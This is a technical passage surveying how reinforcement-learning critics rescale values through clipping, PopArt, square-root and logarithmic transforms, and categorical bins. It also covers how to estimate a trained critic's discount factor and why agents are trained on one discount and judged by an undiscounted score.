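Designers rescale mainly because large targets make training unstable. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues showed in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that doubling the targets quadruples the updates to every layer below the last one. This happens because the error doubles and so do the last layer's weights, which multiply the error during backpropagation. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes values in an endless task about ten times as large, so at the same learning rate those updates can become a hundred times as large.

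An affine change multiplies every value by one positive constant and may add another. It keeps the order of the values and their relative spacing. With values of 10, 20 and 40, the second gap is twice the first before and after the change. A square root, which is nonlinear, keeps the order but changes the relative spacing, so the second gap becomes only 1.4 times the first. Clipping replaces everything beyond a limit with the limit, so 20 and 40 may become the same number and can't be told apart afterward.

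### Clipped rewards

DQN, DeepMind's deep Q-learning agent for Atari games, learned from rewards clipped to the range −1 to 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can bring up to 1,600 points and a small pellet brings 10, but after clipping both count as 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that the agent then maximizes how often it scores rather than how much. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw, where every policy that hits at least one pin becomes optimal with clipped rewards.

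Clipping rewards also caps values at 1/(1−γ). In Ms. Pac-Man, an output of 20 is then a discounted count of scoring events. It could represent 200 discounted points from pellets or 32,000 from ghosts, and knowing γ doesn't help distinguish them.

### Rewards divided by a running standard deviation

The usual code for PPO, a popular actor-critic algorithm, scales rewards instead. According to *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), it keeps a rolling discounted sum of the rewards and divides each reward by the standard deviation of that sum, σ, without subtracting the mean. Multiplying the critic's output by σ undoes this affine change. The code also clips rewards, usually to ±5 or ±10, so information about rare, very large rewards can still be lost.

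The discount factor affects both the value and the divisor. If rewards are independent across steps, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the rolling discounted sum has a standard deviation of 1/√(1−γ²).

| γ | Value in reward units | Divisor σ | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.1 | 14 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 22 | 45 |

The output still grows with γ, but only in proportion to the square root of the horizon. If the reward is instead constant within each long episode but differs between episodes, σ grows in proportion to the horizon, and the output hardly depends on γ.

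The divisor is not one of the network's weights, so an observer also needs the saved training statistics to undo the rescaling. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023), which uses the critic left over from training a language model with PPO to guide the model's writing, describes how some PPO code divides the rewards in each batch by that batch's own standard deviation. This factor changes from batch to batch and is unknown after training, so the critic's values cannot be added to raw rewards. Other code estimates a mean and a standard deviation once, before PPO training, and keeps them fixed, so the rescaling is easy to undo.

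A running statistic may not be necessary. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020), dividing rewards by a fixed constant worked as well as dividing them by a running standard deviation on simulated robot tasks. On three of the tasks, scaling more than doubled the average reward compared with no scaling.

Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, leave the rewards alone and divide the TD error, so the critic's outputs stay in reward units. They reject the simple idea of dividing by the effective horizon, because the largest possible error grows with the horizon while the typical error is often much smaller. Their divisor is the square root of

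Var(r) + Var(γ) · E[G²],

where Var is the variance and G the return. Even a constant γ has some variance here, because they count it as zero on the last step of an episode. With the rewards from the table, γ = 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the divisor is about 3.3, far below the horizon of 100.

### PopArt

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed PopArt, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets", as a replacement for clipping. The algorithm keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the training targets. The network produces a normalized output n, which the algorithm trains to match (target − μ)/σ, and the value in reward units is

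V = σn + μ.

Changing μ and σ alone would change the value estimate of every state, so the algorithm adjusts the last layer at the same time. It multiplies the layer's weights by σ/σ′ and replaces its bias b with (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′, where the primes mark the new statistics. Suppose μ is 40, σ is 10 and the network outputs 0.5 for some state, which gives a value of 45. If larger targets then move the statistics to μ′ = 50 and σ′ = 20, the adjusted network outputs −0.25 for that state, and the value is still 20 × (−0.25) + 50 = 45.

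PopArt can make a critic's raw outputs independent of the discount factor. In the two-state loop with rewards of 0 and 2, the values are about ten times as large at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9. Once a critic with PopArt has learned them, its raw outputs are −1 and 1 in both cases if it visits the states equally often, because μ accounts for the values' offset and σ for their spacing.

In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained one agent on 57 Atari games, with a separate μ and σ for each game. They measured scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human performance. PopArt raised the median score from 59.7% to 110.7% with clipped rewards and from 0.3% to 107.0% with unclipped rewards. A normalized critic output of 1 means something different in each game, so an observer needs that game's μ and σ to interpret it.

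PopArt doesn't solve every problem of scale. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), an actor-critic agent learned a simple catching game almost perfectly at the normal reward scale. With rewards 1,000 times as large, it failed without PopArt and scored 0.996 with it. With rewards one-thousandth as large, it failed with or without PopArt. Pohlen and colleagues tried PopArt in their Atari agent and found that it did clearly worse than their own method. They suspect that very large rewards reached the network before PopArt's running statistics had adapted.

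### Square roots and logarithms

The method that Pohlen and colleagues preferred is a nonlinear function that compresses large values:

h(x) = sign(x)(√(|x|+1) − 1) + εx

Here ε is a small constant, 0.01 in their agent, which keeps the inverse well behaved. The training target is h(r + γh⁻¹(Q(s′, a′))). The algorithm converts the next estimate back into reward units, discounts it, adds the reward and compresses the result, so γ keeps its usual meaning. The inverse is

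h⁻¹(y) = sign(y)( ((√(1 + 4ε(|y| + 1 + ε)) − 1) / 2ε)² − 1 ).

Two later DeepMind agents, R2D2 and MuZero, use the same function with ε = 0.001. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) uses a logarithm for DreamerV3, an agent that learns by imagining the results of its actions. The function, symlog, is sign(x) ln(|x|+1), and its inverse, symexp, is sign(x)(exp(|x|) − 1).

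| Value in reward units | h with ε = 0.001 | symlog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 109 | 9.2 |

For a steady reward of 1 per step, each tenfold increase in the horizon beyond 10 steps multiplies the output of h by three to four and adds a little over 2 to the output of symlog. The same change in value also changes either output less when the value is large. In reward units, an increase from 0 to 1 raises h by 0.42, but an increase from 1,000 to 1,001 raises it by only 0.017.

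### What chance does to a nonlinear transform

In a deterministic environment, inverting h gives the correct value, and Pohlen and colleagues prove that the optimal policy stays the same. They have no such guarantee for stochastic environments.

Suppose a state leads to a coin toss for 100 or nothing, so its value is 50. The targets are h(100) = 9.15 half the time and h(0) = 0 the other half. A network trained to minimize the squared error learns their average, 4.57. The inverse of 4.57 is 29.7, which is 41% below the true value. With symlog in place of h, the estimate is about 9.

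This happens because both functions are concave for positive values (they flatten out as values grow), so averaging after the compression gives large payoffs too little weight. For losses the error has the opposite sign. For example, a coin toss between −100 and 0 is estimated at −29.7, but its true value is −50.

The error can also change the agent's choices. An agent that compares these estimates takes a certain 40 over the coin toss for 100, although the toss is worth more on average. In *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) show that the size of the error generally differs between actions, so the action with the highest estimate may not be the best one.

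The size of the error depends on the discount factor. If the toss happens now but pays out 69 steps later, the prize has a discounted value of 50 at γ = 0.99, and the estimate falls 37% short. At γ = 0.9 the discounted value is only 0.07, where h is almost linear, and the estimate falls less than 1% short.

In practice, the benefits can outweigh the bias. Pohlen and colleagues' agent, trained with γ = 0.999, beat the average human on 40 of 42 Atari games and did significantly worse without the rescaling function h.

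### A logarithm that makes low discounts workable

When the discount factor is low, values far from a reward become tiny. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) studies why deep Q-learning tends to fail in this setting. It bases its explanation on the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state.

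The test was a row of 50 states with a positive reward at the left end and a negative one at the right end, so going left is best for any discount factor γ. With a table that stored a separate value for each state and action, the agent learned to go left at every γ. When neighbouring states shared weights, as they do in a neural network, learning failed below a certain γ, and this threshold rose as more states shared weights.

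Van Seijen and colleagues tested whether the problem was that the action gaps were too small. Multiplying the rewards, and therefore the gaps, by 100 didn't help. They also tested whether the gaps were too small relative to the values. If so, adding 100 to all the values should have made performance worse, but it made no significant difference. They concluded that the problem comes from how much the gaps differ in size from state to state.

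In a corridor with a reward of 1 at the end, walking on with d steps to go is worth γᵈ, and stepping back is worth γᵈ⁺² because it adds two steps. At γ = 0.9, the gap between these values is 0.066 at a distance of 10 steps and 0.000005 at 100. An error too small to change which action looks better at 10 steps can therefore be thousands of times larger than the gap at 100. The logarithms of the two values differ by −2 ln γ, or 0.21, at every distance.

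Their method therefore trains the network on f(x) = c ln(x + γᵏ) + d, where the constants c and d only scale and shift the output (d no longer denotes a distance). The constant k sets the smallest value the network can represent well, which is roughly the value of a reward of 1 that is k steps away.

Using a logarithm alone would introduce the bias from the coin toss, so the method averages in two stages. It first moves the old estimate a small part of the way towards the new target in reward units, then moves the network's output towards the logarithm of the result. The logarithm is nearly linear over such small moves, so the bias is small, and it vanishes if the first step size shrinks to zero during training. Because negative numbers have no real logarithm, the network has one output for positive rewards and one for negative rewards. The value is the difference between the two after the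 logarithm is inverted.

With this method, learning on the row of 50 states also succeeded at low discounts. On six Atari games that van Seijen and colleagues used for tuning, the best discount was 0.96 for their version of DQN and 0.99 for ordinary DQN, corresponding to horizons of 25 and 100 steps. Much lower discounts, such as 0.5, brought no further improvement.

An observer needs γ to decode this critic, because the inverse of f is e^((x−d)/c) − γᵏ. The two outputs should also be interpreted together, because only their combined value represents an expected return. Fatemi and Tavakoli, who extend the method to other functions and to more than two kinds of reward, warn that a single output does not represent the expected return from its own kind of reward.

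### Categorical critics

Many recent critics produce a set of probabilities instead of one number. Designers choose a range from v_min to v_max, called the support, and divide it into evenly spaced bins. The network assigns a probability to each bin, and the value is the average of the bin positions weighted by these probabilities. Training then resembles classification. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) found in *Stop Regressing* that training this way works better than minimizing the squared error, with gains of about 30% on Atari games with one type of large network and 67% on robotic manipulation.

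They compared three ways of turning a training target into probabilities:

- Two-hot coding splits the probability between the two nearest bins. With bins at whole numbers, a target of 3.7 puts 0.3 on bin 3 and 0.7 on bin 4.
- HL-Gauss, which gave the most notable results, spreads the probability over about six bins in the shape of a bell curve.
- C51 shifts and shrinks the whole set of probabilities predicted for the next state, so the network learns the distribution of the return and not only its average.

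Only C51's probabilities can be read as a forecast of possible outcomes. In the other two methods, each target starts out as a single number. A coin toss on the next step still produces two peaks, because the targets differ from one toss to the next, but a toss ten steps away produces only one, because the next state's estimate has already averaged over it.

The discount determines how wide the support must be. For rewards between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), the range that *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024) uses. With 101 bins, neighbouring bins are 1 apart at γ = 0.99 and 10 apart at γ = 0.999. The two states in the two-state loop differ in value by about 1 at either discount, which is about the full spacing between bins at γ = 0.99 but only a tenth of it at γ = 0.999.

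A support that is too narrow acts like clipping. If it ends at 10, states worth 50 and 500 both get estimates of at most 10. Values near the edge are also distorted. With HL-Gauss at its usual width, the estimate for a target exactly at the upper end is about 0.7 of a bin too low, because half of the Gaussian falls outside the support.

Designers can combine bins with a nonlinear transform. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, compresses values with h and uses 601 bins, one at each integer from −300 to 300. These bins cover about ±58,700 in reward units, which is enough for a steady reward of up to 176 per step at γ = 0.997. *Continuous Control for Searching and Planning with a Learned Model* (2020) adapts MuZero to other tasks with only 21 bins, from −10 to 10, which cover about ±117 if ε is the same.

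MuZero averages the bins before inverting h, so its estimate for the coin toss would be 29.7. DreamerV3 avoids this bias by averaging the bin positions directly in reward units. Hafner and colleagues space these positions exponentially, from symexp(−20) to symexp(20), or about ±485 million. With equal probabilities of 100 and 0, the estimate is the correct 50. DreamerV3 also rescales returns when it trains the actor, but this doesn't affect the critic's output.

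### From a raw output to reward units

| Method | How to recover the value | What the observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped rewards | not possible | – |
| Running standard deviation | multiply by σ | σ |
| PopArt | σn + μ | σ and μ |
| h or symlog, single output | apply the inverse | ε for h, nothing for symlog |
| Logarithmic mapping | invert both outputs, then subtract | c, k, γ and each output's d |
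| Categorical critic | average the bin positions | the support |
| Categorical critic with h (MuZero) | average the bins, then invert | the support and ε |

Suppose a MuZero-style critic, trained at γ = 0.997 on unclipped rewards, assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to bins 11, 12 and 13. The average bin index is 0.2 × 11 + 0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 13 = 12.1.

We then apply h⁻¹ with ε = 0.001. The expression under the root is 1 + 0.004 × 13.101 = 1.0524, and its square root is 1.02587. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 0.002 gives 12.93. Squaring that and subtracting 1 gives a value of 166.3 in reward units.

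After the inversion, multiplying the value by 1−γ = 0.003 gives the equivalent steady reward, 0.5 per step. Skipping the inversion and multiplying 12.1 by 0.003 would give 0.036 per step, about a fourteenth of the correct figure.

### Critics of 2025 and 2026

Categorical critics are now common in agents that learn from stored experience. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as widely adopted and builds on two agents that use them, SimbaV2 and BRC.

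SimbaV2, from *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), combines a fixed support with scaled rewards. It keeps a running discounted return and divides each reward by either the standard deviation of that return or the largest return so far divided by the upper end of the support, whichever is larger. If the support ends at 5 and the largest return so far is 400, the divisor is at least 80. A higher γ leads to larger returns and a larger divisor, so the outputs stay in the same range and their size gives little indication of the discount.

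Lee and colleagues do not center the rewards, because shifting them can change the best policy when episodes end. Their printed formula for the running return multiplies the previous total by 1−γ instead of the expected γ. At γ = 0.99, this would make the divisor depend almost entirely on individual rewards, so anyone decoding such a critic should check which factor the code uses.

*TD-MPC2* (2023), a robot-control agent that uses 101 bins, introduced the rule XQCfD uses to set γ from the episode length. When one network learns many tasks, each task has its own γ, so an observer must know which task an output belongs to in order to interpret it.

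In *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Osa and Harada (2026) learn the support, the range of values the critic's bins cover, because an agent's returns can change greatly as it improves and no fixed range suits the whole of training. Their method adjusts both ends of the range, keeping it as narrow as possible while still covering the targets. It matched HL-Gauss with a fixed range on most robot tasks and did better on several, especially those with humanoid robots. Because the values each bin represents change during training, anyone interpreting the critic needs the end points from the same moment as the weights.

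The choice is simpler for language models trained on problems with a right or wrong answer. *Start Classifying* (2026) uses γ = 1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so every value lies between 0 and 1. Its 101 bins run from −0.1 to 1.1, leaving a small margin at each end, and their probability-weighted average directly estimates the probability of a correct answer.

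## Estimating the discount of a trained critic

A checkpoint (a saved copy of a network's weights) often comes without its training settings, including γ. Anyone who can run the agent and record its states, rewards and critic outputs can still estimate γ, because the Bellman equation relates these quantities and γ is the only unknown. Both estimators below follow from that equation.

### The ramp before a single reward

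When a single certain reward lies ahead, each value on the way to it is γ times the next one. Dividing one output by the next therefore gives γ. For example, outputs of 49.5 and 50 give 0.99.

One pair of outputs is not enough in practice. If each may be off by 5%, the estimate could fall anywhere between about 0.9 and 1.09. It is better to compare outputs k steps apart:

γ = (V(sₜ) / V(sₜ₊ₖ))^(1/k)

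If the output doubles over 69 steps, γ is the 69th root of one half, or 0.99. With the same 5% errors, the estimate falls between 0.9886 and 0.9914, a horizon of 87 to 117 steps. With outputs from a whole path, the observer can fit a straight line to their logarithms, which rise by −ln γ per step.

Multiplying all outputs by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. If the values rise from 50 to 100 over 69 steps and the network's outputs are all 100 too high, the ratio is 150/200 and the estimated discount is 0.996, which corresponds to a horizon of 240 steps. Using the ratio of the differences between three equally spaced outputs avoids this problem. With the same offset, values of 25, 50 and 100 at intervals of 69 steps become outputs of 125, 150 and 200. The differences are still 25 and 50, and their ratio of one half again gives 0.99.

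### Regression on ordinary play

Many tasks never offer such a clean stretch. A regression can use every recorded step instead. For an accurate critic,

V(s) = r + γV(s′) − δ,

where the TD error δ averages zero in every state. This looks like an ordinary regression of V(s) on r and V(s′), in which the coefficient on V(s′) would be γ. However, ordinary least squares gives a biased answer, because V(s′) includes the effects of chance events that have not yet happened in s.

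Suppose γ is 0.99, the agent visits two states equally often, and neither gives an immediate reward:

| V(s) | V(s′), each with probability ½ | Average V(s′) |
|---|---|---|
| 39.6 | 30 or 50 | 40 |
| 59.4 | 50 or 70 | 60 |

V(s) is always 39.6 when V(s′) is 30 and always 59.4 when V(s′) is 70. When V(s′) is 50, V(s) can be either and averages 49.5. The average V(s) therefore rises by 9.9 for every 20-point increase in V(s′), so least squares gives a coefficient of 0.495. Taken as the discount factor, this would mean a horizon of about 2 steps instead of 100.

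Grouping the steps by their starting state gives the right answer. The two averages in the last column differ by 20 and the two starting values by 19.8, so γ = 19.8/20 = 0.99. Instrumental variables extend this idea to data with many states. An instrument is a quantity that helps predict V(s′) but is unrelated to the chance events that follow s. Any function of s that helps predict V(s′) will do, including V(s) itself or the activations of the network's last hidden layer, which are often called features. If z is the instrument, minus its average, and the outputs are in reward units, then

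γ = E[z(V(s) − r)] / E[zV(s′)].

Choosing the γ that minimizes the squared TD errors doesn't work either. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) split the mean squared TD error into the squared Bellman error, which is zero for a correct critic, and γ² times the variance of the next state's value. They use this to explain why minimizing squared TD errors gives the wrong network weights. When the weights are fixed and γ is unknown, the variance term lowers the estimate of γ. In the example above, the squared error is smallest at γ = 0.953, a horizon of 21 steps.

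Rawat and Rust also write TD learning as a set of conditions on the weights. For each weight, the TD error times the output's sensitivity to that weight must average zero. Training adjusts the weights until these conditions hold for a given γ. The estimator takes the trained weights and solves the same conditions for γ. For the last layer of a critic trained on squared errors, the sensitivities are the features. Using the features as instruments therefore works even if the network is too small to represent the true values, as long as training has converged and the observer's data resemble the training data.

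### What rescaling does to the estimate

A critic with PopArt outputs n, where V = σn + μ. Substituting this into the Bellman equation and dividing by σ gives

n(s) = E[ r/σ + γn(s′) ] − (1−γ)μ/σ.

The coefficient on the next output is still γ, so the observer can run the regression on raw outputs without knowing σ or μ. The other coefficients help recover σ and μ. With σ = 10, μ = 40 and γ = 0.99, the coefficient on r is 0.1 and the constant is −0.04. Because the coefficient on r is now unknown too, the regression needs at least two instruments besides the constant, such as n(s) and one feature.

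The constant has more than one possible explanation. A reward-centered critic with an average reward of 0.4 and the same σ also has a constant of −0.04. The regression must use the same rewards as training, so if the designers clipped them, the observer has to clip them too.

With a nonlinear transform, no single coefficient describes the relation between successive outputs. If the network outputs f(V), then on a deterministic step with no reward, a small change in the next output changes the current output by γf′(V(s))/f′(V(s′)) times as much, where f′ is the slope of f. This factor equals γ everywhere only if f is a straight line.

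The square root is especially misleading. On a ramp, √V(s) = √γ · √V(s′), so a critic that outputs square roots at γ = 0.99 looks exactly like an unscaled critic at γ = 0.995, which has twice the horizon. A logarithm is easier to detect because the estimate of γ changes along the ramp. With symlog at γ = 0.99, the ratio of successive outputs is 0.996 when the value is near 10 and 0.998 when it is near 100. In either case, the observer should invert the transform before estimating γ.

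### Termination, exploration and incomplete training

Suppose an episode ends with probability p after each step and gives no further reward. On the way to a single reward, V(s) is then γ(1−p) times the value of the next state if the episode continues. With γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, the ramp gives 0.9801, and values along surviving paths double about every 34 steps instead of every 69. The observer can correct the ramp estimate by dividing it by 1−p, the share of steps that episodes survive. The regression gives the same wrong answer if the observer drops the final step of each episode. Keeping those steps and setting V(s′) to zero corrects this, because the instruments then average over termination along with the other chance outcomes.

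Both corrections assume that the recorded episodes end as often as those used in training. Suppose a robot's critic was trained in a simulator where 1% of steps ended in a fall, and the observer records its outputs in a simulator where the robot never falls. The critic still outputs the values it learned in training, so the observer estimates a discount of 0.98 and sees no terminations to correct for. The observer cannot detect this mistake from the outputs alone, because discounting and termination have the same effect on values.

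With Q-learning, the values belong to the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, while the recorded agent may still be exploring. Suppose the agent walks down a corridor towards a reward and takes 20% of its steps backwards. It advances only 0.6 steps per move on average, so its highest Q value grows as if γ were 0.994. The observer can avoid this error by comparing Q(s, a) for the action taken with r + γ max Q(s′, a′), since the Bellman equation relating them holds for exploratory actions too. The instruments may then depend on the action as well as the state.

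An undertrained critic may not satisfy any Bellman equation. Its estimates for states far from a reward may still be near zero, where they started. If the critic correctly outputs 50 at one state but only 12.5 at a state 69 steps earlier, where the correct value is 25, the discount estimated from the ramp is 0.98 instead of 0.99.

Values can be wrong even when their TD errors are small. Rawat and Rust point out that adding a constant C to every correct value creates a Bellman error of only (1−γ)C. At γ = 0.99, values that are all 100 too high miss their targets by 1 on average. The regression's intercept absorbs this shift, so the estimate of γ can be right even when the values are wrong.

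A useful check is to repeat the regression with different features as instruments and on different parts of the task. If the critic satisfies a single Bellman equation, the estimates should agree apart from sampling noise. Disagreement may be due to incomplete training, a nonlinear transform or a termination risk that varies between states.

### What behaviour alone reveals

Sometimes only the actor or a record of the agent's behavior is available. Economists have long faced this problem with people, because they can observe people's choices but not their values. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, start from the standard negative result that, for any discount factor from 0 up to 1, some reward function explains the observed choices perfectly.

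An observer can't infer an agent's discount from its choices alone, because those choices depend on r + γV(s′) and the observer can't tell how much of this total is immediate reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows how an observer can explain the behaviour of an agent with discount γ using another discount γ̂, by adding (γ − γ̂)V(s′) to the reward for reaching s′. If γ is 0.99 and the observer assumes 0.9, this adds 4.5 to the reward for reaching a state worth 50. A patient agent heading for a distant reward therefore behaves exactly like a less patient one that receives rewards along the way.

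*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general formula for agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices random. For any policy π and any function ν of the state, the reward

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) − γE[ν(s′)] + ν(s)

makes π optimal and ν its value function. (In a task with a fixed end, r, π and ν may also depend on the time step.) Setting ν to zero removes γ from the formula. An agent that goes left 70% of the time then has a reward of −0.36 for left and −1.20 for right, and these rewards explain its behaviour at every discount factor.

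When the reward is known, each choice an agent makes rules out some values of γ, and further choices can narrow the range. But a single choice may be consistent with two separate ranges. In Samiei and colleagues' example, an agent that turns left may have a γ below about 0.28 or above about 0.72.

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, infer a whole discount curve from the moments when an agent switches from one action to another. The two actions must be equally valuable at those moments, so the method computes both values under candidate curves and looks for the curve that minimizes the squared differences between them. It requires the reward, a model of the environment and a formula for the curve. They use a hyperbolic formula with two parameters.

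Schultheis and colleagues tested their method for estimating discount curves on a simulated investor who could spend income or save it for interest, and on an agent choosing between a small reward nearby and a large one further away. They generated the data from the model itself and added noise to the switching times. In both tasks the mismatch was low near the true parameters. The tests did not include human choices, where the assumed reward might be wrong. The method also treats the discount curve as a survival curve, so it cannot separate impatience from an expected risk of termination.

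When the reward is unknown, a partial restriction on it may be enough to estimate the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord assume that an action gives the same immediate reward in two states but leads to different prospects. Any difference in how often people choose it must then come from the discounted future. This yields an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. The equation can have several solutions, but their number is finite once values near 1 are excluded. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) requires at least two such restrictions for people who give extra weight to the present, because their discounting has two unknown parameters.

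Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, use weaker assumptions, such as that a payoff rises with market profitability. They applied this assumption to crop choices in an Iowa county from 2012 to 2023. For fields where farmers planted corn after corn about 40% of the time, it implied a discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848, a horizon of roughly three to seven planting decisions. They report that most studies of this kind fix the discount factor at a value between 0.9 and 0.99.

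Comparing agents that share an unknown reward but have different discounts, such as agents trained on the same game, can also help identify their discounts. Yao and colleagues study this case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. Each additional agent adds more equations than unknowns, so fewer combinations of discounts can explain all the policies with one reward. With three agents, a search over discounts spaced 0.01 apart found that only the true combination worked in each of three small tasks. With two agents in the simplest task, some reward could explain both policies for every pair of different discounts they tried, and about 40% of these rewards led to poor decisions in new versions of the task.

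That search used exact policies. Yao and colleagues' practical algorithms recovered the order of the discounts but not their values. In the simplest task, one algorithm estimated true discounts of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95 as 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98. The last error lengthens the horizon from 20 steps to 50. This algorithm only has to match the agents' behaviour within a tolerance, so it accepts more combinations than the exact search does.

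Knowing an agent's discount is not enough to identify its reward from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2025) study this problem in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. They consider agents that choose better actions more often but not always, in tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps. If two discount curves give different relative weights to the current reward and the next one, then in nearly every such task, any reward has an alternative that produces the same behaviour under one curve but different behaviour under the other. The result covers both hyperbolic and exponential curves, so a reward inferred from an agent with γ = 0.99 may not predict what the agent would do at γ = 0.9.

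## Why agents are trained on one discount and judged on another

Researchers usually judge an agent by an undiscounted total, such as its game score, the distance a robot walks or the share of tasks it completes, because they rarely care about discounted reward for its own sake. The evaluation discount is then 1, while the critic learns with a discount of about 0.99. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) describes this combination as the usual practice with actor-critic methods.

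### Why designers avoid γ = 1

Besides limiting the risk of overfitting to scarce data, designers train with a discount factor below 1 to help learning converge, reduce variance and avoid long-horizon values, which are difficult for a network to learn.

Each pass of the Bellman equation over all states multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Cutting the error to 1% of its initial value therefore takes up to 459 passes at γ = 0.99 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999. In an endless task with γ = 1, the error is no longer guaranteed to shrink.

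Variance grows with the horizon too. If the rewards in a 1,000-step episode are independent with a standard deviation of 1, their undiscounted sum has a standard deviation of about 32, while their discounted sum at γ = 0.99 has a standard deviation of about 7. An action whose effects appear within a few steps changes both sums by about the same amount, so the agent needs about 20 times as many episodes to detect that change at γ = 1.

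Zhang and colleagues tested whether variance explains the whole benefit of discounting. They trained PPO on simulated robot tasks, judged it by undiscounted reward and tried critics with γ between 0.95 and 1. The best discount was always below 1, and γ = 1 usually lowered performance. They then switched the critic's training targets from whole-episode sums to one-step TD targets, which vary less. This helped the γ = 1 critic in four tasks, but discounts below 1 still worked better.

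Averaging each target over several sampled actions reduced the variance further. At γ = 0.99 the extra samples did little or no harm, but at γ = 1 they caused a large drop in four of six tasks. The extra samples led to states on which the critic had not trained, so the drop suggests that the γ = 1 critic generalized worse.

In a last test, the critic predicted the undiscounted sum of the next H rewards, which changes the horizon without multiplying the next estimate by γ. When the network learned only horizons up to H, an H below the full episode length usually worked best. When it learned all horizons up to 1,024 steps regardless of H, the longest H was almost always among the best. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a long horizon makes it harder for the network's shared layers to learn useful features, but they do not claim that the difficulty always rises with γ.

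### Blackwell's threshold

Training on a discount does no harm if the best discounted policy is also the best undiscounted one. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that any task with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the proof.

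For a fixed policy, the Bellman equations form a linear system, so the value of each state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a state is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies, there is a discount factor below 1 above which their ranking in every state stays fixed.

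Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as a threshold above which every optimal discounted policy is also Blackwell-optimal, meaning that it stays optimal as the discount factor rises toward 1. Such a policy also earns the highest possible average reward. A policy with the highest average reward may not be Blackwell-optimal, however, because a one-time reward, however large, does not change the long-run average.

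In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 in 2 steps and a reward of 3 in 12 steps, the threshold discount factor is 0.896. If the larger reward came 1,000 steps after the smaller one instead of 10, the threshold would be 0.9989, a horizon of about 910 steps. To calculate the threshold, the designers would need to know how long an action's consequences can take to appear, which the agent is often supposed to find out.

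Worst-case bounds offer little help. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) considers tasks with integer rewards and rational transition probabilities. It bounds the threshold using the number of states, the size of the rewards and the common denominator of the probabilities. It cites tasks with n states in which the required horizon is on the order of 2^(n/3) steps, or about a million for 60 states.

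Below the threshold, the optimal discounted policy can fail to ever reach the goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row and a goal at one end. From the other end, the five steps to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while staying put costs 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.9, the total discounted cost is 10 for staying and 11.4 for walking to the goal, so the optimal policy is to stay. Walking becomes optimal only when γ is above about 0.916.

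### The missing weight in actor-critic methods

Suppose the designers use an actor-critic method to maximize the expected discounted return from the start of an episode. The gradient of this objective, the direction in which a small change to the actor's weights raises it fastest, is

∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ].

Here ∇log π is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely, and Q measures how good that action was. Q discounts rewards back to step t, and γᵗ discounts them from there to step 0. At γ = 0.99, an improvement at step 300 counts 5% as much as the same improvement at step 0.

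Most implementations leave out the weight γᵗ and treat every step equally, while still using a discounted critic. *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Thomas, 2014) pointed out this omission in a family of methods that had been claimed to follow the true gradient. Thomas also derived versions that restore the weight, but recommended them only where maximizing discounted reward is essential, because they make almost no use of data from late in an episode.

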